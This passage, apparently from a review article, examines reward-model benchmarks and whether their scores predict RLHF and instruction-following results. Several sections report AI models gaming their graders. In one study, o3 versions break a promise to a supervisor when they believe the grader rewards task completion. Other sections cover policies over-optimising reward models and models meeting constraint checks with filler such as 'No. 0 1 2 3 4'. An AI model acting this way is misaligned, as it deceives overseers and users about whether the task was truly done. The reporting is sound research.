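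GPT-4o's answers were long and formatted. The team had it strip out the formatting to make a second version and summarise the result to make a short third one. Three versions of each answer give nine possible comparisons. Number the styles from 1 for the short version to 3 for the long, formatted one, and let $a_{ij}$ be a reward model's accuracy when the right answer has style $i$ and the wrong answer style $j$. The benchmark reports three averages:

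$$\text{Easy} = \frac{a_{21}+a_{31}+a_{32}}{3}, \qquad \text{Normal} = \frac{a_{11}+a_{22}+a_{33}}{3}, \qquad \text{Hard} = \frac{a_{12}+a_{13}+a_{23}}{3}.$$

The gap between a reward model's Easy and Hard scores measures how much style affects its choices. A model that always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard, while one that ignored style would score the same on Easy, Normal and Hard. The Normal score measures how well the model recognises the right answer when style favours neither answer.

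The control is imperfect for general questions, where the long, unformatted wrong answers average 406 tokens and the right ones 351, so a preference for length can lower a reward model's score somewhat even on Normal. In mathematics the averages are almost equal, at 504 tokens for wrong answers and 500 for right ones.

Developers have tried to separate quality from length in reward models by scoring each one. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, for example, scores correctness and verbosity separately. When Liu and colleagues plotted these scores, right and wrong answers separated clearly only for safety questions, where one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies. They overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

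*Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of how to remove biases from reward models, reprints RM-Bench scores for older and newer models:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 92.4 | 75.2 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 83.9 | 73.2 | 56.9 |
| Internlm2-20b-reward | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
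| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

The first four models score nearly the same on Normal but differ by up to 20 points on Hard. They recognise right answers about equally well and differ mainly in how much style affects their scores. The OffsetBias model, trained on pairs designed to counter surface appeal, scores higher than the first two on Hard but lower on Easy.

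The debiasing method in *Patterning in Practice* makes a similar trade-off. Applied to a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, it raised the Hard score from 42.4% to 52.6% but lowered the Easy score from 87.6% to 82.0%. The Normal score rose only from 70.6% to 71.2%. The method reduced the influence of style on the model's scores without making the model much better at finding errors.

The newest models in the table score higher than older ones on both Normal and Hard. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 14 points higher on Normal and 28 points higher on Hard than the older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model.

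### Better data, same formula

The newer Skywork models use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for paired comparisons, so the loss does not explain their improvement. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the training data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million.

In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs, using search engines for facts and having a language model run any code. The team trained a reward model, tested it on the checked pairs, and used the results to decide which new pairs to label next. If the reward model gives the right answer in a checked pair a probability $p$ of winning, the number of similar new pairs to fetch is at most

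$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

For each pair the reward model got wrong, the pipeline added eight similar pairs. It added four if the model was right with 60% confidence, and only one if the model was right with 90% confidence. Language models then labelled the new pairs, using human-checked examples in the prompt. After eight rounds, a second stage selected and relabelled millions more pairs without human involvement.

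The procedure resembles adversarial filtering in that both look for a model's mistakes, but here the mistakes are added to the training data. It reduces the risk of collecting mislabelled pairs because, in the first stage, the team looks for mistakes only on pairs that people have checked.

### One right answer among four

*RewardBench 2*, released in June 2025 and published at the ICLR conference in 2026, has 1,865 prompts in six sections. In most sections, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, so random guessing gets 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Earlier benchmarks mostly reused prompts from well-known tests, which developers may already have used to train their reward models.

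Scores on four answers look worse than scores on pairs, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough way to convert them. Suppose the right answer is $w$ times as strong as each of the wrong ones. Then

$$P(\text{beats one}) = \frac{w}{w+1}, \qquad P(\text{beats all three}) = \frac{w}{w+3}.$$

A reward model that picks the right answer in 90% of pairs has $w = 9$ and would pick the right answer among four 75% of the time. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, and by this estimate the change from two answers to four could alone account for most of the drop.

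Two of the sections concern instruction following. The Focus section has 495 prompts and uses LLMBar's method. A language model slightly rewrites the user's question, and answers to the rewritten versions become the wrong answers. For example, one user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The three wrong answers instead cover the bomb's effect on international relations, its effect on the environment, and American public opinion about it.

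The Precise Instruction Following section has 160 prompts. The team added a requirement to each, such as answering without the letter "u", and used small programs to find one answer that met it and three that didn't. They also checked by hand that meeting the requirement hadn't made the answer worse in other ways. In one case, a user asks for the root meaning of the word "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The wrong answers give much the same explanation as the right one, but two of them put emoji only at the very end.

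Reward models find these sections very unequal in difficulty:

| Evaluator | Average of six sections | Focus | Precise Instruction Following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 66.3 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 95.4 | 37.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 90.3 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 79.5 | 80.5 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 76.5 | 86.2 | 41.9 |

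QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 95.4% at detecting answers that address the wrong question, but it picks the answer that meets an exact requirement only 37.2% of the time. By the conversion above, that is comparable to winning 64% of pairs. With 160 prompts, the 37.2% figure could be off by seven or eight points either way, but it would still be above chance and far below 95.4%.

This is probably because the two sections need different kinds of reading. A reward model can reject an answer about the environment on overall impression, because the whole answer is off topic. An answer that is only missing an emoji still has the right topic, facts and tone, so the model has to check for that detail. Focus is also easier than LLMBar's Neighbor subset in one respect. Its design doesn't assign the right answer to a weaker writer, so a reward model can score well without having to discount surface appeal.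 The team checked by hand that its method of producing wrong answers worked, whereas Zeng and colleagues read every pair.

Experiments in *RewardBench 2* also suggest that the two skills are separate. The team trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter starting point on two sets of preferences. The best model trained on the Tulu data, which GPT-4o had labelled, scored 71.3% on Focus, while the best trained on the older Skywork data scored 93.7%. On Precise Instruction Following, they scored 35.6% and 37.5%. Using a larger base model didn't raise this score either. With both datasets combined, a reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 41.9%, and one built on the 8-billion version scored 44.4%.

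The low scores are most worrying for requirements that a program can't easily check, such as "no opinion" in the library example, because a reward model that fails to detect a missing emoji may well miss violations of these requirements too.

### Did developers tune their models to the first benchmark?

Chat Hard scores have risen considerably since 2024. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 89.7% for its own reward model and 88.4% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 76.8% for ArmoRM. Since LLMBar's Adversarial pairs make up 70% of Chat Hard, a model that scores 89.7% must get at least 85% of them right.

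But progress on these pairs has not always carried over to similar tests. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, perhaps in a slightly different version, scored 46.6% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons. By the time that model came out, developers had begun to train on pairs made in the same way as LLMBar's. Training on such pairs can teach a reward model to detect answers to the wrong question without removing its bias toward long, formatted text.

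*RewardBench 2* raises the possibility of "metric capture", meaning that developers had tuned their models to the first RewardBench. Scores on the two benchmarks agreed more closely for reward models the RewardBench 2 team had trained itself than for other developers' models. If other developers had selected models for their scores on the first RewardBench, those scores would have risen without a matching gain elsewhere, which would weaken the agreement.

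This is weak evidence at best. Other developers' models vary more in design, which would also reduce the agreement. The team's own collection included reward models deliberately trained on reversed preferences, and a few models that fail every test will make any two benchmarks look consistent.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to above 90%, scores on newer benchmarks rose in some cases, fell in others and sometimes did not change. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the ranking included far fewer independent attempts than it seemed to. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 95.0% on RewardBench and Internlm2-20b-reward scored 90.2%, yet Internlm2 scored 17 points higher on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons. This can happen without cheating, because developers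 who keep whichever version scores best on a public test will gradually fit their models to its peculiarities.

### The latest scores

*Skill-RM* (June 2026) compares recent evaluators on several benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, by then almost a year old, was still among the strongest, with 84.1% on RewardBench 2 and 92.8% on RM-Bench. RM-Bench's overall score is the mean of its Easy, Normal and Hard scores. Even with 100% on Easy and Normal, the model would need 78.4% on Hard to average 92.8%. When RM-Bench was released, the model with the best overall score got 70.1% overall and 46.6% on Hard.

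Other kinds of evaluator in the comparison were not clearly better. RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter reward model that writes out its reasoning before it decides, scored 71.0% on RewardBench 2 and 83.9% on RM-Bench. A system in which a language model of the same size judges answers against written criteria scored 82.3% and 88.1% on the same benchmarks.

The best reward models now have little trouble with the tests that reward models failed in 2023 and 2024, but they still struggle with exact requirements. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.3% on Precise Instruction Following, so about one time in three it gave its highest score to an answer that broke the user's stated rule. Each of those prompts adds only one requirement, while real instructions often contain several, which is one reason Wen and colleagues built the harder IF-RewardBench.

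## Does a higher benchmark score give a better model after training?

A higher benchmark score gives a better model after training only up to a point. Very inaccurate reward models train bad policies, but once a reward model is reasonably accurate, a higher score often brings no further improvement. Scores are a better guide to how well best-of-N sampling will work, where the reward model only picks among finished answers.

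### Where developers use the scores

Developers can compare two reward models directly by training a policy with each and testing the results, but this takes much more compute than running a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* reports that its benchmark took about eight minutes to run on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, while each RLHF run occupied 16 GPUs for two days. A developer can therefore use benchmark scores to cut a long list of candidates to a few before training any policies. Scores on separate sections also show where a reward model is weak. If it does badly on exact requirements, the developer can collect more training pairs of that kind or have a program check those requirements instead.

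Developers also use reward models to filter training data, as in rejection sampling. Only the order of the scores matters for this, as for best-of-N sampling. In RLHF, their sizes matter too, because they determine how strongly each answer changes the policy.

### Choosing among sixteen answers

*RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models to see whether its benchmark predicts best-of-N results. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had learned from example answers but had not yet been through RLHF, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets covering mathematics, coding, factual questions and other skills. Each reward model then chose one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average grade of the answers it chose was 0.87.

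Very bad reward models, such as those trained on reversed preferences, probably account for some of that figure. Across the 17 reward models for which the paper lists both scores, the correlation is 0.92, but it drops to 0.66 without the three that score lowest on the benchmark. The benchmark is therefore better at identifying bad reward models than at ranking good ones.

The link was also weaker for the skills that adversarial pairs test. Benchmark scores predicted results less well on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. Scores on the Focus section predicted results on the seven test sets less well than scores on most other sections did. The team notes that IFEval results are also less closely linked to results on the other test sets, and that none of the seven directly measures what Focus does. The experiment therefore can't show how much a user gains from a reward model that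 rejects answers to the wrong question.

The team deliberately chose a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger models got so many of the 16 right that the choice of reward model made little difference. Liu and colleagues, who built RM-Bench, found a similar link on coding and mathematics problems, using answers from an older 13-billion-parameter model.

### Training results level off

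The same team then used 17 reward models for RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately or otherwise poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
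| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first row, reward models 19 points apart on the benchmark produced policies that performed almost equally well. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.6. A model trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3, so the data or the policy may have limited performance.

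The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training, yet even this mismatch was associated with a large loss. Without the three poor reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72, because the highest scorers were the mismatched ones. The first RewardBench and RM-Bench would have misled a developer in the same way, since the three Llama-based models scored higher on both than all nine models in the first row.

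The team concludes that accuracy is necessary for good RLHF results but not sufficient. It advises developers to copy the method behind the top reward model and apply it to their own policy's lineage, rather than download the model itself. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for a mismatch effect is incomplete. Every run used a Tulu policy, so reward models built on Llama Instruct might work poorly for PPO with any policy. Training a Llama Instruct policy with the same reward models would help separate the two explanations. The team also reported only the best checkpoint from each run, so the table would not show whether a policy improved and then got worse.

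### Which scores predict people's votes?

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to measure the result of training. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then scored the answers with nine popular reward models. For each reward model, they labelled the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as chosen and a randomly selected lower-ranked one as rejected. They trained a copy of Llama on each set of labels with DPO and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena. Over six days in September 2024, visitors cast 12,190 votes on the copies and three unmodified models.

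Training with the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, raised Llama's Arena rating from 1178 to 1216. On the Arena's scale, voters would choose that trained copy over the original about 55% of the time. Four of the nine trained copies scored slightly below the original, but the margins of error are too wide to show that training harmed them.

The team compared these ratings with scores on its new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part has 16,038 pairs of answers labeled with earlier Arena votes. The other has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that programs marked right or wrong. Plain accuracy on the voted pairs predicted the ratings best. A reward model's ability to rank 20 chat models from best to worst barely predicted them, probably because such a ranking averages out the mistakes on single answers that affect training.

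A reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the performance of the model trained with it better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that the model being trained can exploit any weakness in the reward model, so strength elsewhere doesn't make up for it. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites similar evidence as a reason to design leaderboards to expose shortcomings instead of averaging scores.

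Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. However, the team had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, and differences among nine similar scores could easily be noise. The 0.80 correlation is also uncertain. With nine reward models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, and the team found it after trying many combinations of measure and category. The voted pairs also had an advantage as predictors because they came from the same website as the final votes.

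Those votes are a weak measure of instruction following. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy on answers to IFEval prompts and the Arena rating of the copy trained with it is only about 0.16, compared with about 0.75 for mathematics. A developer who needs a policy to obey exact requirements can't assume that a reward model will produce one just because the policy it trains wins votes.

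### A perfect ranking can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy can learn very slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model, because accuracy does not measure the gap between two scores.

Suppose a policy writes each of three library summaries a third of the time, and two reward models score them:

| Summary | True quality | Model A | Model B |
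|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences, no opinion | 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| Two sentences, one opinion | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Five sentences, one opinion | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.2 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B gets one wrong, because it scores the worst summary above the middle one. In a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, training changes the number for answer $i$ at the rate

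$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the answer, $r_i$ its score and $\bar r$ the average score. For the best summary, the rate is $\tfrac13 \times 0.01 \approx 0.003$ with Model A and $\tfrac13 \times 0.6 = 0.2$ with Model B. When training starts, the true quality of the policy's summaries rises 40 times as fast with the less accurate model.

If these were the only possible answers, a developer could fix Model A by multiplying its scores. Developers often put scores on a common scale, but that doesn't help if most of a reward model's scale is taken up by answers the policy never writes. For example, a reward model might score sensible summaries far above gibberish but give all the sensible ones nearly the same score.

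Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the average squared distance between a score and the mean, taken over answers the policy is likely to write. If $V$ is the average variance at the start of training, the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least

$$t \ge c\,V^{-1/3},$$

where $c$ depends on other features of the training. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

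The experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each of six reward models, using ArmoRM's scores to stand in for true quality. One artificial reward model ranked every answer exactly as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together. It improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that were right on only about 60% to 66% of the policy's own answers. The variance of a reward model's scores correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass through the training prompts, and combining variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gain, partly because the artificial model had perfect accuracy and low variance.

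High variance isn't enough either. In a test with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own scores the most, but the model was too inaccurate to raise true quality as much. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy, because a reward model's scores can vary widely across one policy's answers but little across another's. This might explain the poor PPO results with Llama-based reward models, though the *RewardBench 2* paper doesn't report their variance.

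Best-of-N sampling avoids the problem. Model A would pick the best summary every time, since a lead of 0.01 is enough. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. A developer who plans to run RLHF should also have the policy write a few hundred answers and check that the reward model's scores for them vary.

### When the score rises and quality falls

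A policy can also over-optimise an imperfect reward model. As training continues, the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this in 2022 by treating one reward model's scores as the true measure of answer quality and training a policy against another.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used the same kind of substitute to ask how well accuracy predicts the damage. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. Each took a turn as the true judge of quality, with the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one they calculated

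$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is average true quality, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy trained on the copy and $\pi^*$ the policy trained on the true judge. If training on the true judge would raise quality from 2 to 6 and training on the copy raises it to 5, the result is 0.75.

The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies. Accuracy on Chat Hard, the section made up mostly of LLMBar pairs, predicted PPO results on ordinary chat prompts with a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.35 for accuracy on the ordinary chat pairs themselves. Accuracy on the safety pairs was a better predictor than either, at 0.61.

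This is some of the most direct evidence that adversarial pairs help predict training results. But these reward models differed because of random errors in their labels, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when one reward model consistently favours polish and another doesn't, which is the difference LLMBar's pairs reveal.

Random errors have a fairly mild effect. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both are normally distributed around zero, and $d$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality. An answer with score $r$ then has an expected true quality of $d \times r$. Wen and colleagues worked out the link between $d$ and accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple form:

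$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt d}{\pi}.$$

At 75% accuracy, $d$ is 0.5, so half of any rise in the score is real improvement, compared with only about a tenth at 60% accuracy. But true quality never falls in this model, because a higher score always means a better answer on average.

Quality falls only if the errors grow as the score rises. A bias towards length can cause this, because the longest summaries get the most undeserved credit and training makes them more common. Wen and colleagues found that when one reward model served as the true judge, quality hardly fell however hard they optimised. When another served as the judge, quality fell for nearly every copy, including copies of similar accuracy. Frick and colleagues similarly found that many reward models eventually began to choose worse programs on a coding test as the number of answers to choose from increased,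 up to 32.

Pairwise accuracy can miss this because it weights every pair equally, while training concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. Developers usually limit the damage by stopping training early or penalizing drift from the starting model.

### Learning to please the grader

A policy might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking policy behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

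The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy trained on documents that reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers trained the beliefs in because a model that read them in a prompt might recognise a test and act accordingly.

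They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The team also ran 14 coding evaluations with documents about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set those other parties against each other, the models' choices changed much less over training, which suggests that later versions weren't simply better at applying what they had read.

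Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Switching the grader's supposed preference changed behaviour by 33 percentage points on average in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and by 86 points in a version trained to exploit flaws in its tests.

These results cover a narrow set of tasks, mostly coding, and the grader in the documents was an automatic code scorer, so a chat model trained with an ordinary reward model might not act the same way. The results still show a risk that no reward-model benchmark can measure, because these benchmarks test the grader and not what the policy has learned about it. A policy that has learned to aim for a high score from its grader could write a perfect two-sentence summary in training and still add the warm opening and the opinion later, if something in a new prompt suggests that they would score higher.

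## Does choosing the right answer show that a model follows instructions?

Choosing the right answer is weak evidence that a model will follow the same instruction when it writes. Models that judge well usually write well too, but that pattern across models does little to predict whether a particular model will follow a particular instruction.

Choosing the right answer does not prove that a model follows instructions. A model can pick the two-sentence library summary over the warm five-sentence one without understanding the request, and a model that understands the request can still fail to obey it.

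A model can choose the right answer without understanding the request. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat did well on LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, perhaps only because it favours plain answers. LLMBar's gold labels also show only which answer is better. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) rejects the benchmark for this reason. The better answer may still break the instruction, and the label doesn't show what the worse one got wrong. The paper's benchmark, VIFBench, has 820 items, each with a single answer and a label for whether that answer meets the instruction's constraints.

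A model that understands an instruction won't necessarily follow it, either. It can count the sentences in a finished summary, but to write one it has to plan the ending before reaching it. A model that follows instructions when writing summaries may still be a poor judge of them.

### A policy's own probabilities

Judging and writing are most closely linked in models trained with DPO, because a developer can use answer pairs to score the same model that writes the answers. RewardBench does this with an implicit reward, which depends on how much training changed each answer's probability, but a model writes according to its current probabilities.

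Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, looked at the current probabilities instead. They define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the other answer. Most of the trained models they tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On pairs from AlpacaFarm, four well-known chat models scored 40% to 42%. Preferred answers tend to be longer, which lowers their probability, but even after a correction for length these four models scored only 53% or 54%.

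The DPO loss helps explain this. Let $y_c$ be the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and

$$c = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}$$

the head start that the rejected answer has in the reference model. The loss on the pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)} + c\right]\right).$$

The chosen answer is at least as probable as the rejected one when the logarithm inside the brackets is zero or more, which means that

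$$L \le -\log \sigma(\beta c).$$

Suppose two library summaries are each 50 words long, and the reference model gives the one with an opinion 22,000 times the probability of the neutral one. An average advantage of about 22% per word is enough to produce this ratio. Here $c$ is about 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at 0.69 and must fall to 0.31 before the neutral summary becomes the more probable. If training raises the neutral summary's relative probability a hundredfold, the loss falls to 0.49 and the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the model is still 220 times as likely to write the summary with the opinion.

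In practice, training corrects few of a model's wrong rankings. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on conversations that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and tracked how it ranked 1,000 of the training pairs. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked in the wrong order.

A model can learn to rank the better of two answers higher without becoming more likely to write it, because many other answers are possible. Suppose training makes the neutral summary ten times less likely and the opinionated one a million times less likely. The model may now rank the two correctly, but it writes the neutral summary less often than before, and the lost probability has gone to answers that nobody compared. Chen and colleagues also tracked win rate, the share of comparisons in which a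 GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's answers. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together early in training, but later win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

These models were small, and the datasets recorded general preferences, so a ranking accuracy of 54% doesn't mean a model disobeys 46% of instructions. But the condition on the loss holds for a model of any size.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, found a similar gap with explicit instructions. They compared the probability a model assigned to an answer with the same model's yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer was correct. One prompt required an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. The model assigned a high probability to a short email with too few, but rejected that email when asked to check it.

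Across the test prompts, Gemma 2 9B gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one only 57.5% of the time. The correlation between its probabilities and its own verdicts was 0.16. Much of the problem was that short, generic text is probable whatever the prompt. The team corrected for this by subtracting the text's log probability without the prompt:

$$s(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y).$$

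With this score, the model ranked 81.0% of the comparisons correctly, and the correlation with its verdicts rose to 0.44. The model's probabilities therefore contained information about which answers followed the instructions, but the model doesn't use the corrected score when it writes. The experiment used only 20 test prompts, with candidate answers from GPT-4o mini. The team later trained models to close the gap, but did not show that the training changed the answers those models would write.

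### Tests that make the model write

The most direct way to test whether a model follows instructions is to have it write an answer, then check the answer. IFEval, which Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, such as a minimum length, a required keyword or a particular format. One prompt is a request for a poem of at least 350 words about eucalyptus trees.

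IFEval has a strict score and a loose one. The loose score also accepts an answer that passes after the scoring program removes its first or last line or some of its formatting, so an opening such as "Here is your poem" doesn't cause a failure. Such allowances can hide failures to follow instructions. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports a test of 15 models in which Gemini Pro put its answer inside the required tags only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the test's scoring program checked the whole response, so the model lost no credit for leaving them out.

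By 2025 IFEval was close to saturation, with some models of only 2 billion parameters scoring above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned the 25 constraint types and not the general skill, since developers were generating training data from the same list. They built IFBench to find out. It has 58 new types of constraint and 300 prompts, drawn from real chatbot conversations that had not been released. One constraint requires two statements for every question. People checked that each constraint made sense with its request. (Peng and colleagues also used the name IFBench in 2025, for an unrelated benchmark that tests reward models.)

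Tulu 3 8B scored 82.4% on IFEval but only 28.9% on IFBench, a newer test on which GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. IFBench scores have since risen unevenly. In May 2026, Ai2, which developed IFBench, listed Grok 4.20 at 82.9%, GPT-5.5 at 75.9% and the leading Claude models between 54.3% and 58.6% (Ai2, 2026).

Pyatkin and colleagues also tested whether training a model to prefer answers that follow instructions teaches it to follow them. They trained one copy of a Tulu model with DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer met every constraint and the rejected one broke at least one. A second copy wrote its own answers to the same prompts, and a program rewarded it for the constraints it met. The first copy scored 79.7% on IFEval and the second scored 89.7%. On IFBench's unfamiliar constraints, they scored 29.3% and 30.6%, a difference of about four prompts. The answers in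 the pairs came from five other models, so the second copy's advantage on IFEval may come partly from training on its own answers.

### Passing the check without doing the task

IFBench's programs check whether an answer meets the added constraint, but not whether it deals with the request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model explained a topic well when given only the request. When also told to include exactly five numbers in its answer, it wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full credit. Among the frontier models they tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers to the request.

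Training against the same programs makes this worse. One of Pyatkin and colleagues' models had to solve a pricing problem for a flower shop, include certain keywords, and write at least 972 words. It filled its answer by repeating the keywords.

Yoon and colleagues propose a training method, CALIF, that uses the model's own probabilities to keep its answers on topic. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. A frozen copy of the model then calculates the average log probability per token of both answers, given the request alone. During training, an answer that meets at least one constraint receives a bonus if its average falls between those two values. An answer below the range receives only the usual reward for constraints, and one above it receives no reward.

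The upper limit is there because predictable text is not necessarily good. When the team simply rewarded high probability, a small Qwen model began to repeat itself. Its answers became more than three times as long, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10.

The table gives averages over five model configurations on IFBench, with GPT-5.6 Sol rating quality.

| Training | Constraints met | Quality, out of 10 |
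|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 27.0% | 4.5 |
| Reward for constraints only | 44.9% | 3.0 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.6 |

The quality ratings probably exaggerate the damage, because the judge saw the request without the constraint. Even the best recipe that never repeats a word will be worse than one written without that limit. But the constraint doesn't excuse answering with a row of five numbers. A high IFBench score shows that a model can meet unusual constraints, but someone still has to check that it did the task.

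### Instructions that training discourages

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow instructions that conflict with habits learned in training. As in LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the conventionally attractive answer is wrong, but here the model has to write the right answer rather than choose it. The benchmark has 1,012 questions of eight types, with half the questions in Chinese and half in English. Some ask for code without comments, deliberate errors in a text, or wrong answers to simple questions. One asks for advice on several points without bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks.

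Language models grade the answers. The team chose a grading model and prompt for each type of question, which raised grading accuracy from 88% to 98% on answers that experts had checked. Accuracy on new answers may be somewhat lower because the team picked the combinations that scored best.

On the English questions, the 2025 models o3, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 scored 75.7%, 73.7% and 50.3%. These are averages, and a model's score can differ greatly between types of instruction. Claude 4 Opus scored 90.3% when it had to give wrong answers on purpose but 29.6% on faulty questions that it had to correct. gpt-oss-120b showed the opposite pattern, scoring 32.6% on the first type and 65.9% on the second.

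Rankings also changed between the two benchmarks. The non-thinking version of Qwen3-235B came fifth among 15 models on IFEval but near the bottom on Inverse IFEval. It scored 40.3% on the English questions, compared with 54.2% for the version that thinks first. The team suggests that thinking lets a model draft an answer, notice that it has fallen back on a habit, and correct it. If so, thinking helps partly because the model can judge its own draft before answering.

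### Are good judges also good writers?

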